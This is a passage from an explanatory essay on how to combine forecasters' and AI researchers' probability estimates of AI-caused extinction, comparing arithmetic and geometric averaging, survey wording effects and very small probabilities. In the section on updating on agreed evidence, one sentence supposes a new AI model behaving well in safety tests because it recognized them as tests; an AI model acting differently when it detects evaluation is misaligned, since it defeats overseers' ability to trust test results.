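| AI extinction risk ÷ nuclear extinction risk | 5.8 | 10 | 5.8 |
| AI extinction risk ÷ non-anthropogenic extinction risk | 14 | 200 | 117 |
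| AI, nuclear and non-anthropogenic risks together, as a share of all extinction risk | 90% | 50% | 48% |

A foundation dividing its budget between AI and nuclear weapons would get nearly the same ratio from the arithmetic and geometric averages, even though the two differ about twentyfold on the size of each yearly risk. But AI looks about 14 times as dangerous as asteroids and volcanoes under the arithmetic rule and more than 100 times as dangerous under the geometric one, because so many participants gave extremely small probabilities for natural extinction.

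The bottom row of the table shows that the geometric pool depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Participants estimated the total risk of extinction separately from the risk from each cause. The arithmetic pools for the three listed causes nearly add up to the pool for the total, with a tenth left for unlisted causes, mainly pathogens. The geometric pools for the three causes add up to less than half of the geometric pool for the total. Pathogens can't plausibly fill that gap, since the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered and natural pathogens combined was 0.012%. The medians have the same problem as the geometric pools. Dividing the geometric pool for AI by the one for the total gives AI 40% of extinction risk, but those two numbers are inconsistent with each other. With arithmetic pools, the share is 73%.

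### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its surveys are much larger than the XPT, but participants only answer a questionnaire and don't debate their answers or write up their reasons. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. One question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity, or disempower it in a similarly permanent and severe way. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

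The mean (the arithmetic pool) is 16%, more than three times the median of 5%. People in the lower half gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean, and the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers on average say 16%" both accurately describe the same answers, so journalists can choose whichever suits their story.

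The questionnaire also included a narrower version, about human *inability to control* future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome. Dickens noticed that the answers were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. They should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Dickens took this as a sign that respondents weren't thinking carefully. But the wording may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, in which case the higher answers might be the better considered ones. It is also possible that no individual contradicted themselves, since fewer than half of the 2,778 participants answered the broader question and the two versions may have gone largely to different people.

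A third figure from 2023, a mean of 14.4%, appears in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) as the risk within 100 years. The means from the three questions thus run from 14.4% to 19.4%, a range of about a third. That is a real weakness in the data, but it is much smaller than the threefold difference between the mean and the median of the answers to a single question. (The effects of wording can be far larger when respondents think in tiny odds, as an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with members of the public suggests.)

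AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that the organizers invited people at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. Three versions of the question together had 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site Smartmania, gives matching rounded figures.

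Between the third and fourth surveys, the median doubled while the mean rose by about an eighth. The doubling may reflect quite a small change of opinion, because when people answer in round numbers, the median can stay the same as opinion shifts and then jump. In the combined answers, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, possibly to 5%, and the mean would have fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

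The respondents are not a representative sample of people who work on AI. Only a tenth of those invited replied. The survey's organizers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find people to invite. A mean or median of the replies gives equal weight to everyone who answered and none to anyone else, which is the headcount problem on a larger scale.

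Self-selection can move the result much further than any change of wording. Organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was between 40% and 60%. These are close together, so there is little sign of the skew that separates the mean from the median among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* names self-selection as a likely reason for the high numbers, since the audience had chosen to attend an event about whether AI might destroy humanity.

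### The missing geometric pools

The published means and medians aren't enough to work out a geometric pool for the AI researchers. Suppose the 2024 respondents fall into four equal groups, three answering 4%, 16% and 53%, and the fourth giving some answer of 1% or less. Any such answer closely fits the survey's published mean of 18.2%, its median of 10% and its middle half of 1% to 25%, but a lower answer gives a lower geometric pool.

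| Answer of the lowest quarter | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.001% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% | 18.3% | 1.0% |

The geometric pool could be nearly half of the arithmetic pool or less than a fifteenth of it, depending on whether "less than 1%" means one in two hundred or one in a million for the most sceptical quarter of AI researchers. Summaries of these surveys don't include this detail because it makes no difference to the statistics they report.

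*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the researchers in the 2023 survey with 241 language models given the same question. It plots the 1,321 human answers on a logarithmic scale, so anyone with that data should be able to calculate a geometric pool for 2023. But the answers ran from 0% to 100%, and the analyst would first have to change or remove those at the two ends. If one respondent in twenty said 0%, for example, replacing those zeros with 0.1% instead of one in a million would raise the pooled odds by a factor of 1.4, which is tolerable. With a larger share of zeros, the result would depend mostly on the analyst's choice of replacement, and a respondent who typed 0 may have meant only "very unlikely".

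Questionnaires that offer ranges instead of free answers, such as the one at Harvard, have the same difficulty. Counting every 40–60% answer as 50% adds little error under either rule. Using the midpoint of a range that starts at zero is also fine for the arithmetic pool, which can be wrong by at most half the width of the range. For the geometric pool, it means guessing how many orders of magnitude below the midpoint the real answers lie.

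## How reliable very small probabilities are, and how much they move the average

Someone who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a billion is making a claim a thousand times stronger than someone who says one in a million. The first figure implies eight expected deaths and the second implies 8,000. The geometric rule treats the gap between them as being as important as the gap between 0.1% and 50%, because the odds differ by a factor of about 1,000 in both cases. Answers this low are not rare. At least a tenth of the XPT superforecasters put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at Thorstad's one in five million or lower. The reliability of a geometric pool therefore depends on whether people who give such small probabilities can tell them apart.

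### What a track record can show

Forecasters are well calibrated at 10% if the events they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. A hundred or so forecasts are enough for a rough check, but the same check at one in a million takes millions of forecasts. If events happen at a rate of one in a million, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in three million tries. A forecaster would therefore need about three million questions without an event before anyone could be reasonably sure that the true rate was lower.

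No forecasting tournament has come close to covering enough events to test one-in-a-million forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, which first identified superforecasters, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, but *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* puts the number of events they covered at just over 500. If each of 500 events had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the chance that even one would happen is about 1 in 2,000.

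A track record can quickly discredit tiny probabilities but can hardly ever confirm them. The Forecasting Research Institute has so far scored 38 of the XPT's questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 events a one-in-a-million chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none of the events happens, the results favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.5. If just one happens, they favour the second by a factor of nearly 7,000.

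Tournaments also give forecasters little reason to work out which very small probability is right. The Good Judgment Project used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is a trillionth of a point for a forecast of one in a million and even less for one in a billion. If it does happen, the penalty for either forecast is almost exactly one point.

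Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College, in comments published by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, said that forecasters in a study he co-wrote gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities. But his example of a difference that matters was between 5% and 2%. Someone who can tell those apart may still be unable to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

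Some tiny probabilities are reliable because they come from a calculation rather than a forecaster's judgement. The chance of winning a lottery, for example, can be worked out from the number of tickets. For AI, the obvious data are a poor guide. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

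A sceptic's estimate of one in a billion usually depends on an argument that could be wrong. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000, however small the risk would be if the argument were right. To defend one in a billion as an overall estimate, the sceptic needs to be almost certain that the argument is right.

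### The XPT wording experiment

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same extinction questions to 912 college graduates. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fall between those of the XPT's superforecasters and experts.

The Institute then went back to people in the same sample and changed the way it asked. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million. These are drops by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, or nearly six orders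 of magnitude. (Some retellings give 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from all causes, but that is the AI figure.)

The second survey changed both the answer format and the examples. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT, one reader suspected that the format had affected the answers, because people associate "1 in X" with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another suspected the list of rare events and proposed testing the two changes separately. Some people would get the rare examples in percentages, with lightning as 0.0003%, and others would get a "1 in X" list that went no lower than a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

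Later work by the Institute suggests that the examples affect respondents' estimates. Ezra Karger, its research director, described this work in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the Institute removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they meant only that the risk is very low, the number they gave depended on the lowest example in the list.

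The "1 in X" format may also have confused people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. Readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Some of the graduates could have made the same mistake when answering, and typed a large X to express a large risk.

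The original 2% isn't necessarily trustworthy either, because answers in percentages also vary with the survey. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found a median of around 15% when it asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. A 2015 survey described in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* offered nothing lower than 1 in 100 and labelled that option "No chance, almost no chance", so people who thought extinction practically impossible would have been recorded as answering 1%. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

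Psychologists have found that people both overestimate and underestimate very small probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research in which people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. One cause is that the scale stops at 0%, so a person whose best guess is 0.01% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by at most 0.01. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, adds that people often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until somebody asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight.

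Examples can correct such errors when somebody knows the right answer. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the answer at about 1 in 50,000, so one example cut her error from a factor of more than 20 to a factor of less than 1.5. That example raised her estimate, whereas those in the extinction survey lowered people's estimates. In 2024 the Institute was running a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on low-probability questions with known answers. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts, but that the results came from only a few hundred people and might not hold up.

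The wording's effect on the XPT's own participants is also unclear. An Institute employee, replying to the comments in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter answered that a smaller effect could still be huge, and imagined superforecasters' estimates dropping by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. That would lower their median estimates for AI extinction from 0.38% and 3% to about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, nearly eliminating the disagreement between the groups. When Karger gave his interview, the Institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

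### How far ten people in a hundred can move each pool

Doubtful answers at the two ends of the scale affect the two averages very differently. Suppose a hundred forecasters all put the risk at 0.1%. Then ten of them change their answer to one in a trillion, or ten change it to 50%, or both happen at once:

| Answers that differ from 0.1% | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
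| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten at one in a trillion | 0.09% | 0.013% | 0.1% |
| Ten at 50% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Ten at one in a trillion and ten at 50% | 5.1% | 0.025% | 0.1% |

The ten sceptics have a tenth of the weight and divided their own odds by a billion, which cut the pooled odds about eightfold. If they had stopped at one in a million, the pooled odds would have halved. The geometric pool therefore depends on whether those ten people meant a millionth or a trillionth, and nobody can check that distinction. The arithmetic pool barely changes in either case.

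The arithmetic pool has the opposite weakness, since ten answers of 50% raise it about fiftyfold. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, rather than that the event is as likely as not. Averaging counts such an answer as a considered forecast of very high risk. Leaving the ten people out, as one might with someone who has no opinion, would return the arithmetic pool to 0.1%.

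This problem also affects the geometric pool, but less. A 50% estimate has log odds of zero, so each one given to mean "no idea" pulls the average towards 50%. Ten of them double the pooled odds in the example.

In a survey, an unusual number of answers at exactly 50%, with few at 40% or 60%, would suggest that some people chose 50% because they had no idea. An analyst could then report the pooled estimate with and without the 50% answers. This isn't possible if the questionnaire offers only ranges. At the Harvard event, the 40–60% range would include both people who had no idea and people who had thought hard about AI and settled on 50%. A separate "don't know" option would help, provided the organizers also reported how many people chose it.

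Dropping every estimate of 50% would be a mistake, because some people mean it. An AI researcher might think that developers will build superhuman systems and that current safety methods have an even chance of working on them. That reason for 50% deserves as much consideration as a sceptic's reason for 0.1%.

### Zeros, floors and trimming

The seven zeros among the XPT's 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 are the extreme case of a tiny probability. The geometric pool depends on how the analyst treats them:

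| Treatment of the seven zeros | Approximate geometric pool |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.43% |
| Replace with 1 in 1,000 | 0.40% |
| Replace with 1 in a million | 0.30% |
| Replace with 1 in a billion | 0.22% |
| Replace with 1 in a quadrillion | 0.12% |

Replacing the zeros with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million divides the pooled odds by 2.4, although no forecaster's answer has changed. Six of the zeros came from the superforecasters, who numbered only 88, so the same change would divide their pooled odds by about four. A similar problem arises with Carlsmith's reviewers, even though none of them answered zero. One answered "below 0.001%", and reading that as one in a billion instead of 0.001% lowers the geometric pool of the twelve estimates from 1.3% to 0.6%.

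Leaving out the zeros can perversely raise the pooled odds when a forecaster becomes more sceptical. Suppose one more person had joined the XPT and answered one in a quadrillion. If that person then changed their answer to zero, the analyst would drop it, and the pooled odds would rise by about a fifth.

Clipping limits how much very small probabilities can move the average. The analyst sets a floor and a ceiling, then moves any forecast outside that range to the nearer limit. With a floor of one in a million, zero and one in a quadrillion would both count as one in a million, and about fifteen of the 163 XPT forecasts would change. A matching ceiling of 99.9999% would change none, because the highest forecast was 92%, so clipping at these symmetric limits would only raise the average.

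The floor is hard to justify. It could sensibly be set at the smallest probability that forecasters can reliably tell apart from smaller ones, and Morris treats finding that probability as a question for experiments. The Institute planned to test whether top forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities are consistent, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth.

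Morris also reports that some advocates of the precautionary principle argue for what amounts to a high floor. If forecasters may be unable to tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, they say, a government should treat a 0.000001% risk of catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, objected that the errors are probably mostly overestimates. People rarely think about chances as low as 0.000001%, he argued, so they are more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse. If he is right, a floor of 0.001% would add to an existing bias toward overestimation.

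Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* examines the opposite policy of treating very low probabilities as zero when making a decision. Any geometric pooling has to be done before this rounding. If each forecaster's estimate were rounded first, a single estimate below the cutoff would make the pooled probability zero.

Trimming doesn't require a floor. In the example with a hundred forecasters, dropping the ten lowest and ten highest answers gives 0.1% in every row of the table, whichever average one uses. But trimming works only if the doubtful answers at each end don't outnumber the answers dropped there. If fifteen people had answered 50% instead of ten, five of those answers would remain and the arithmetic mean would be 3.2%. Trimming also removes extreme answers that people had good reasons for, along with those from people who misread the question.

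The median protects against doubtful answers better than any of these remedies. Pinsent noted that a small group of respondents who write a tiny number when they mean a larger one can't move the median much. But a small group who have correctly seen a danger that the rest missed can't move it much either.

These remedies all assume that the unreliable answers are in the minority. But the wording experiment changed the typical answer, lowering the median by a factor of 600,000. A floor of one in a million wouldn't fix the second set of answers either, because more than half would end up at the floor, and a geometric pool would largely reflect the analyst's choice of floor.

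A better questionnaire might make very small estimates more reliable. Pinsent suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number within it. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply. For instance, someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological threats and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics could see that they have attributed 80% of the total biological risk to natural pandemics.

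Another commenter on Morris's post thought that many forecasters were imagining the loss of 99% or 99.99% of the population, whereas the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors requires a loss of 99.99994%. Asking forecasters about several levels of loss might show whether they had confused them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that if governments wait for concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. But they argue that governments have to set priorities among speculative dangers, and give little attention to some, such as an alien invasion. They also object that attaching a probability to speculation makes it look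 like evidence.

Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, reads the objection as applying to forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events in systems that aren't "purely physical". It doesn't apply to asteroids, because astronomers can calculate orbits and count past impacts. The danger from AI depends on what companies, governments and users decide to do, and nobody has a comparable theory of those decisions. The wording experiment strengthens the objection, because a cost-benefit analysis that used the public's 2% estimate would give a very different answer from one that used their estimate of 1 in 30 million.

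Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she wrote her reply, argues that explicit probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. She also argues that they complement scenario planning and qualitative predictions. This defends forecasts that resolve within a few years well, but it is much less convincing for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because the XPT's superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate so far and still disagree about the long run.

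Narayanan and Kapoor also say that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander replied that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to justify confidence that restrictions do harm. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI, and he was happy to accept the essay's main recommendation to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

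*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, falls between Hickman's position and the essay's. Lohn agrees that little empirical evidence supports p(doom), but thinks that experts' judgement may still be the best evidence available. He recommends that analysts also describe uncertainty in ways that don't require experts to give a probability.

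The main difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is their own comparison with aliens. A government that prepares for one speculative danger and ignores another has to think the first is more likely, more harmful or easier to prevent. Karger similarly says that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts, and that writing them down lets other people disagree with them. Some policies, perhaps including a requirement that companies report serious AI incidents, would help even if the risk were negligible, so they don't depend on an estimate of it. But a long ban on training more capable models would be hard to justify if the risk were one in a billion, so a government considering one needs at least a rough view of how large the risk is.

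## Treating the estimates as shared evidence: the case for the geometric average

The case for the geometric average starts from the idea that each estimate summarizes what one person knows, and that an average should keep as much of that knowledge as possible. Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, argues for it on these grounds and recommends it as the default way to combine forecasts. When models have assumptions that exclude one another, he uses the arithmetic average of their probabilities instead. He gives more weight to forecasters' track records than to any theoretical property of the rule, but most of the dispute has been about the theory.

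### The insider and the outsider

Sevilla imagines an outsider who is fairly uncertain about an event and gives it a 10% chance, and an insider whose privileged information leads them to a very low probability. An insider who says 1 in 10,000 is claiming evidence about ten times as strong as one who says 1 in 1,000, and Sevilla thinks the pooled estimate should reflect that difference.

| Insider's estimate | Arithmetic pool with an outsider at 10% | Geometric pool |
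|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.005% | 0.33% |

The arithmetic pool is about 5% either way. In effect, the outsider's vague answer has erased the insider's precise one.

Alex Mennen, who wrote *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objected that Sevilla gave the geometric pool an unfair advantage by stipulating that the person with the extreme estimate knows more. Anyone who knows which expert is better informed should give that expert more weight, whichever rule they use. If the insider gets 99% of the weight, the arithmetic pool falls to 0.2% in the first case and 0.11% in the second. Sevilla replied that he made the insider better informed only for illustration. He thought discarding the information in the extreme estimate would be a mistake even if the two experts were equally knowledgeable.

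That reply assumes that an extreme estimate contains a lot of information, but Mennen gives an example in which it contains none. Two experts predict the next 20 tosses of a coin. One thinks the coin is ordinary and gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's estimate for that sequence is the extreme one, but only the second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin. The arithmetic pool is 5%, while the geometric pool is about 1 in 3,000, which discards most of what the second expert claims to know even though the first has no information against it.

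The further an estimate has moved from its starting point, the stronger the evidence behind it. People start from very different places on AI risk, so an estimate alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who starts from humanity's long record of survival needs hardly any evidence to say one in a million, while someone who starts out thinking that building machines more capable than people would go badly about half the time needs very strong evidence to say the same. The first person would need a lot of evidence to reach 10%.

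### Updating on agreed evidence

Sevilla's main theoretical argument is about external Bayesianity, an idea Albert Madansky proposed in *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum. Madansky wanted a group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of one person who follows Bayes' rule. For pooled probabilities, this means that pooling before updating on new evidence should give the same result as pooling afterward, as long as everyone agrees how strong the evidence is.

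The geometric pool passes this test. Suppose n people have odds of o₁ to oₙ, and all agree that the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of L. If they update first and then pool, the result is

(L·o₁ × L·o₂ × … × L·oₙ)^(1/n) = L × (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The right-hand side is the original pool after it has been updated on the evidence. The arithmetic pool does not satisfy the equation, as a small example shows. Two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and then see evidence nine times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to 50% and 90%.

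| Order | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Update each person, then pool | 70% | 75% |
| Pool, then update | 79% | 75% |

An agency that took the arithmetic average of these two people's estimates last year would now report 79% if it adjusted that average, but 70% if it surveyed them again and averaged their new estimates.

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, show why this matters by extending the "Dutch book" argument to groups. The argument shows that a person who doesn't follow Bayes' rule will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a group bets according to the arithmetic pool in the table. Before the evidence arrives, it would pay 79 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, provided it gets a refund if the evidence never appears. Once the evidence has arrived, it would sell the same ticket for 70 cents, losing 9 cents.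 A bookmaker can add a small side bet on the evidence so that the group loses money whether or not the evidence appears.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain technical conditions the only externally Bayesian rules are geometric pools with weights that add up to one. Sevilla therefore describes the geometric pool as the only externally Bayesian method that treats all the experts alike.

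This is too strong for a single yes-or-no event such as a catastrophe. Genest's theorem is about probability distributions for an unknown quantity that can take many values. Multiplying everyone's odds by L doesn't change who is in the middle, so in a group with an odd number of people, the median also satisfies the requirement. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden also note that other rules satisfy it, though they call the geometric pool arguably the most natural.

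The requirement also applies only when people agree on the strength of the evidence, and AI researchers often don't. If a new model behaves well in safety tests, one researcher may be reassured while another suspects that the model recognized the tests. The two would then use different values of L, so L can't be taken outside the root.

Mennen's more basic objection is that new evidence also shows which experts to trust, because some of them expected it more than others did. Suppose the evidence in the example had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen, and a 10% chance otherwise. The person at 10% would have given the evidence an 18% chance of appearing, and the person at 50% would have given it a 50% chance. If they had equal weights before, Bayes' rule now gives them 26% and 74%. With those weights, the arithmetic pool of their updated probabilities is 79%, the same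 as when the pooling came first. The geometric pool with the same weights is 83%, whereas pooling first gave 75%. So when the weights respond to evidence in this way, only the arithmetic pool passes the test.

Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but doubted that pooling their probabilities provides such evidence. Mennen answered that the information comes from the new evidence, not from pooling. Mennen's argument is stronger, because an expert who thought the new evidence unlikely made a worse prediction than one who thought it likely. In practice, the weights on AI forecasters might not have changed much, since the XPT's superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate so far.

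### When each person has different evidence

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone sees. As Pettigrew and Weisberg point out, combining opinions is a different problem when people have learned different things, which is usually why we consult several experts.

Suppose two experts both start at 10%, so their odds are 1/9. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence and moves to 25%, or odds of 1/3. Each piece of evidence has therefore tripled the odds. If the two pieces are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely once it is settled whether the event will happen, someone who had both would multiply the odds by three twice:

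1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

Both pools give 25%, because any average of 25% and 25% is 25%. The right answer lies outside the range of the estimates, and it depends on the starting probability:

| Shared starting probability | Effect of each expert's evidence on the odds | Probability with both pieces of evidence | Either pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Multiplies them by 3 | 50% | 25% |
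| 25% | None | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | Divides them by 3 | 10% | 25% |

Extremizing doesn't solve this, because it pushes probabilities away from 50% rather than away from the experts' starting probability, as independent evidence would. With γ = 2, it turns 25% into 10%, which is right if the experts started at 50%. If they started at 10%, the estimate should have risen instead. Nobody has established a shared starting probability for AI extinction, so an analyst can't tell from two identical answers whether the combined probability should be higher or lower.

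Toby Ord has an example in which even multiplying the evidence gives the wrong answer. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one card each to Alice, Bob and Carol. The highest card wins. Alice and Bob look at their own cards, and each privately reports the probability that Carol will win. Alice says 50%. She would have said 0% if she had the king, so she doesn't have it. Bob also says 50%, so he doesn't have it either. Carol must have the king, so the probability that she will win is 100%.

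Any average of the two answers is 50%. Treating the answers as independent evidence does slightly better but is still wrong. Carol's odds of winning started at 1/2, and each answer doubles them, which brings them to 2, a probability of 67%. But the answers aren't independent, because Alice and Bob can't both have the king.

Sevilla thought the players' beliefs depended on each other in an unusual way, and pointed out that the example no longer works if Carol's own forecast is included. She can see the king, so she says 100%, and the geometric pool becomes 100% too, while the arithmetic pool of the three answers is 67%. Sevilla later traced the difficulty to the example breaking a condition in Neyman's work, that each extra forecast should add less information than the one before. Bob's answer adds more than Alice's, because only the two together locate the king.

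AI risk could easily have the same structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if a company releases a dangerous system and the safeguards fail, and that each has an independent 10% chance. The risk is then 1%. An expert on the industry learns that a company is certain to release the system, and raises her estimate to 10%. An expert on safeguards learns that they are certain to fail, and also raises his to 10%. Together they know enough to be sure of a catastrophe, but both ways of averaging their estimates give 10%. They would discover this by explaining their reasons to each other, which is an argument for having forecasters share their reasons before anyone averages their numbers.

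### What would make the geometric pool right

Pettigrew and Weisberg work out how geometric pooling treats separate evidence in the simplest case, tosses of a coin that may be biased. Two people start with the same beliefs about the bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they pool their probabilities for every possible bias geometrically, they get the beliefs of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Someone with all the evidence would have seen 100 heads in 200. The pooled beliefs therefore shift in the right direction but are less confident than they should be, because each person's data counts for only half its real strength. With 50 people, it would count for only a fiftieth.

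Multiplying the probabilities without taking a root would recover all the evidence the first time people pool their estimates, but would double-count some of it if they pooled again. Suppose two people each toss the coin and pool in this way, then each toss it again and pool again. If one sees heads then tails and the other sees tails twice, the second round of pooling counts the first two tosses twice. Both end up with the beliefs of someone who has seen two heads in six tosses, when together they have seen one in four. Researchers who have discussed AI risk with one another for years could make the same error. Taking the root prevents it but understates how much evidence the group has.

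Suppose, in the coin example, that each person reports only a probability of heads on the next toss. Both start with no idea of the coin's bias, and one sees 10 heads in 100 tosses while the other sees 40 in another 100. Their probabilities are 10.8% and 40.2%. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would say 25.2%. The arithmetic pool of the two predictions is 25.5%, while the geometric pool is 22.2%. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, for a wide class of starting beliefs and samples of equal size, pooling geometrically over the possible biases gives the same prediction as averaging the two predictions arithmetically. So even when people's estimates summarize shared evidence, the geometric pool of those estimates may not be the best summary of it.

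The geometric pool is much better suited to cases where everyone has the same evidence but misreads it, with errors as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it. If the evidence supports a probability of 1%, and half the group overestimates the odds by a factor of ten while the other half underestimates them by the same factor, their estimates are 9.2% and 0.1%. The geometric pool is 1%, which is correct, and the arithmetic pool is 4.6%.

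A commenter on Mennen's post proposed a model of this kind, in which forecasters share the real evidence but each also accepts some random false evidence. Mennen objected that with only one forecaster, the geometric pool is just that person's estimate, which is too low if the probability is small. The true log odds could be higher or lower by the same amount, but the increase would raise a small probability more than the decrease would lower it, so the best estimate is somewhat above the reported one. The commenter conceded this, but observed that with many forecasters the errors in log odds cancel, so the geometric pool approaches the right answer and the arithmetic pool doesn't. The median would also approach it.

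Another commenter simulated experts who all watched the same process, each stopping at a random moment. Their information differed only in how recent it was, so the last to stop knew everything the others knew. The geometric pool beat the arithmetic pool across a wide range of settings, and by more when the process was more volatile. The process started at 50%, so estimates far from 50% tended to come from experts who had watched for longer and deserved more influence. If it had started at one in a million, an estimate of 10% would have been the sign of recent information. Mennen first mistook the simulated experts for overconfident ones, but later accepted that this was a sound case for averaging log odds.

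### The link with scoring rules

Neyman instead suggests choosing an averaging method based on how an organization would score forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Two examples are the Brier score, which squares the error, and the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

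For each rule, consider how much better a forecaster who says p does if the event happens than if it doesn't. Counting the Brier penalty as a negative score, the differences are

Brier: −(1 − p)² + p² = 2p − 1;

logarithmic: ln p − ln(1 − p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

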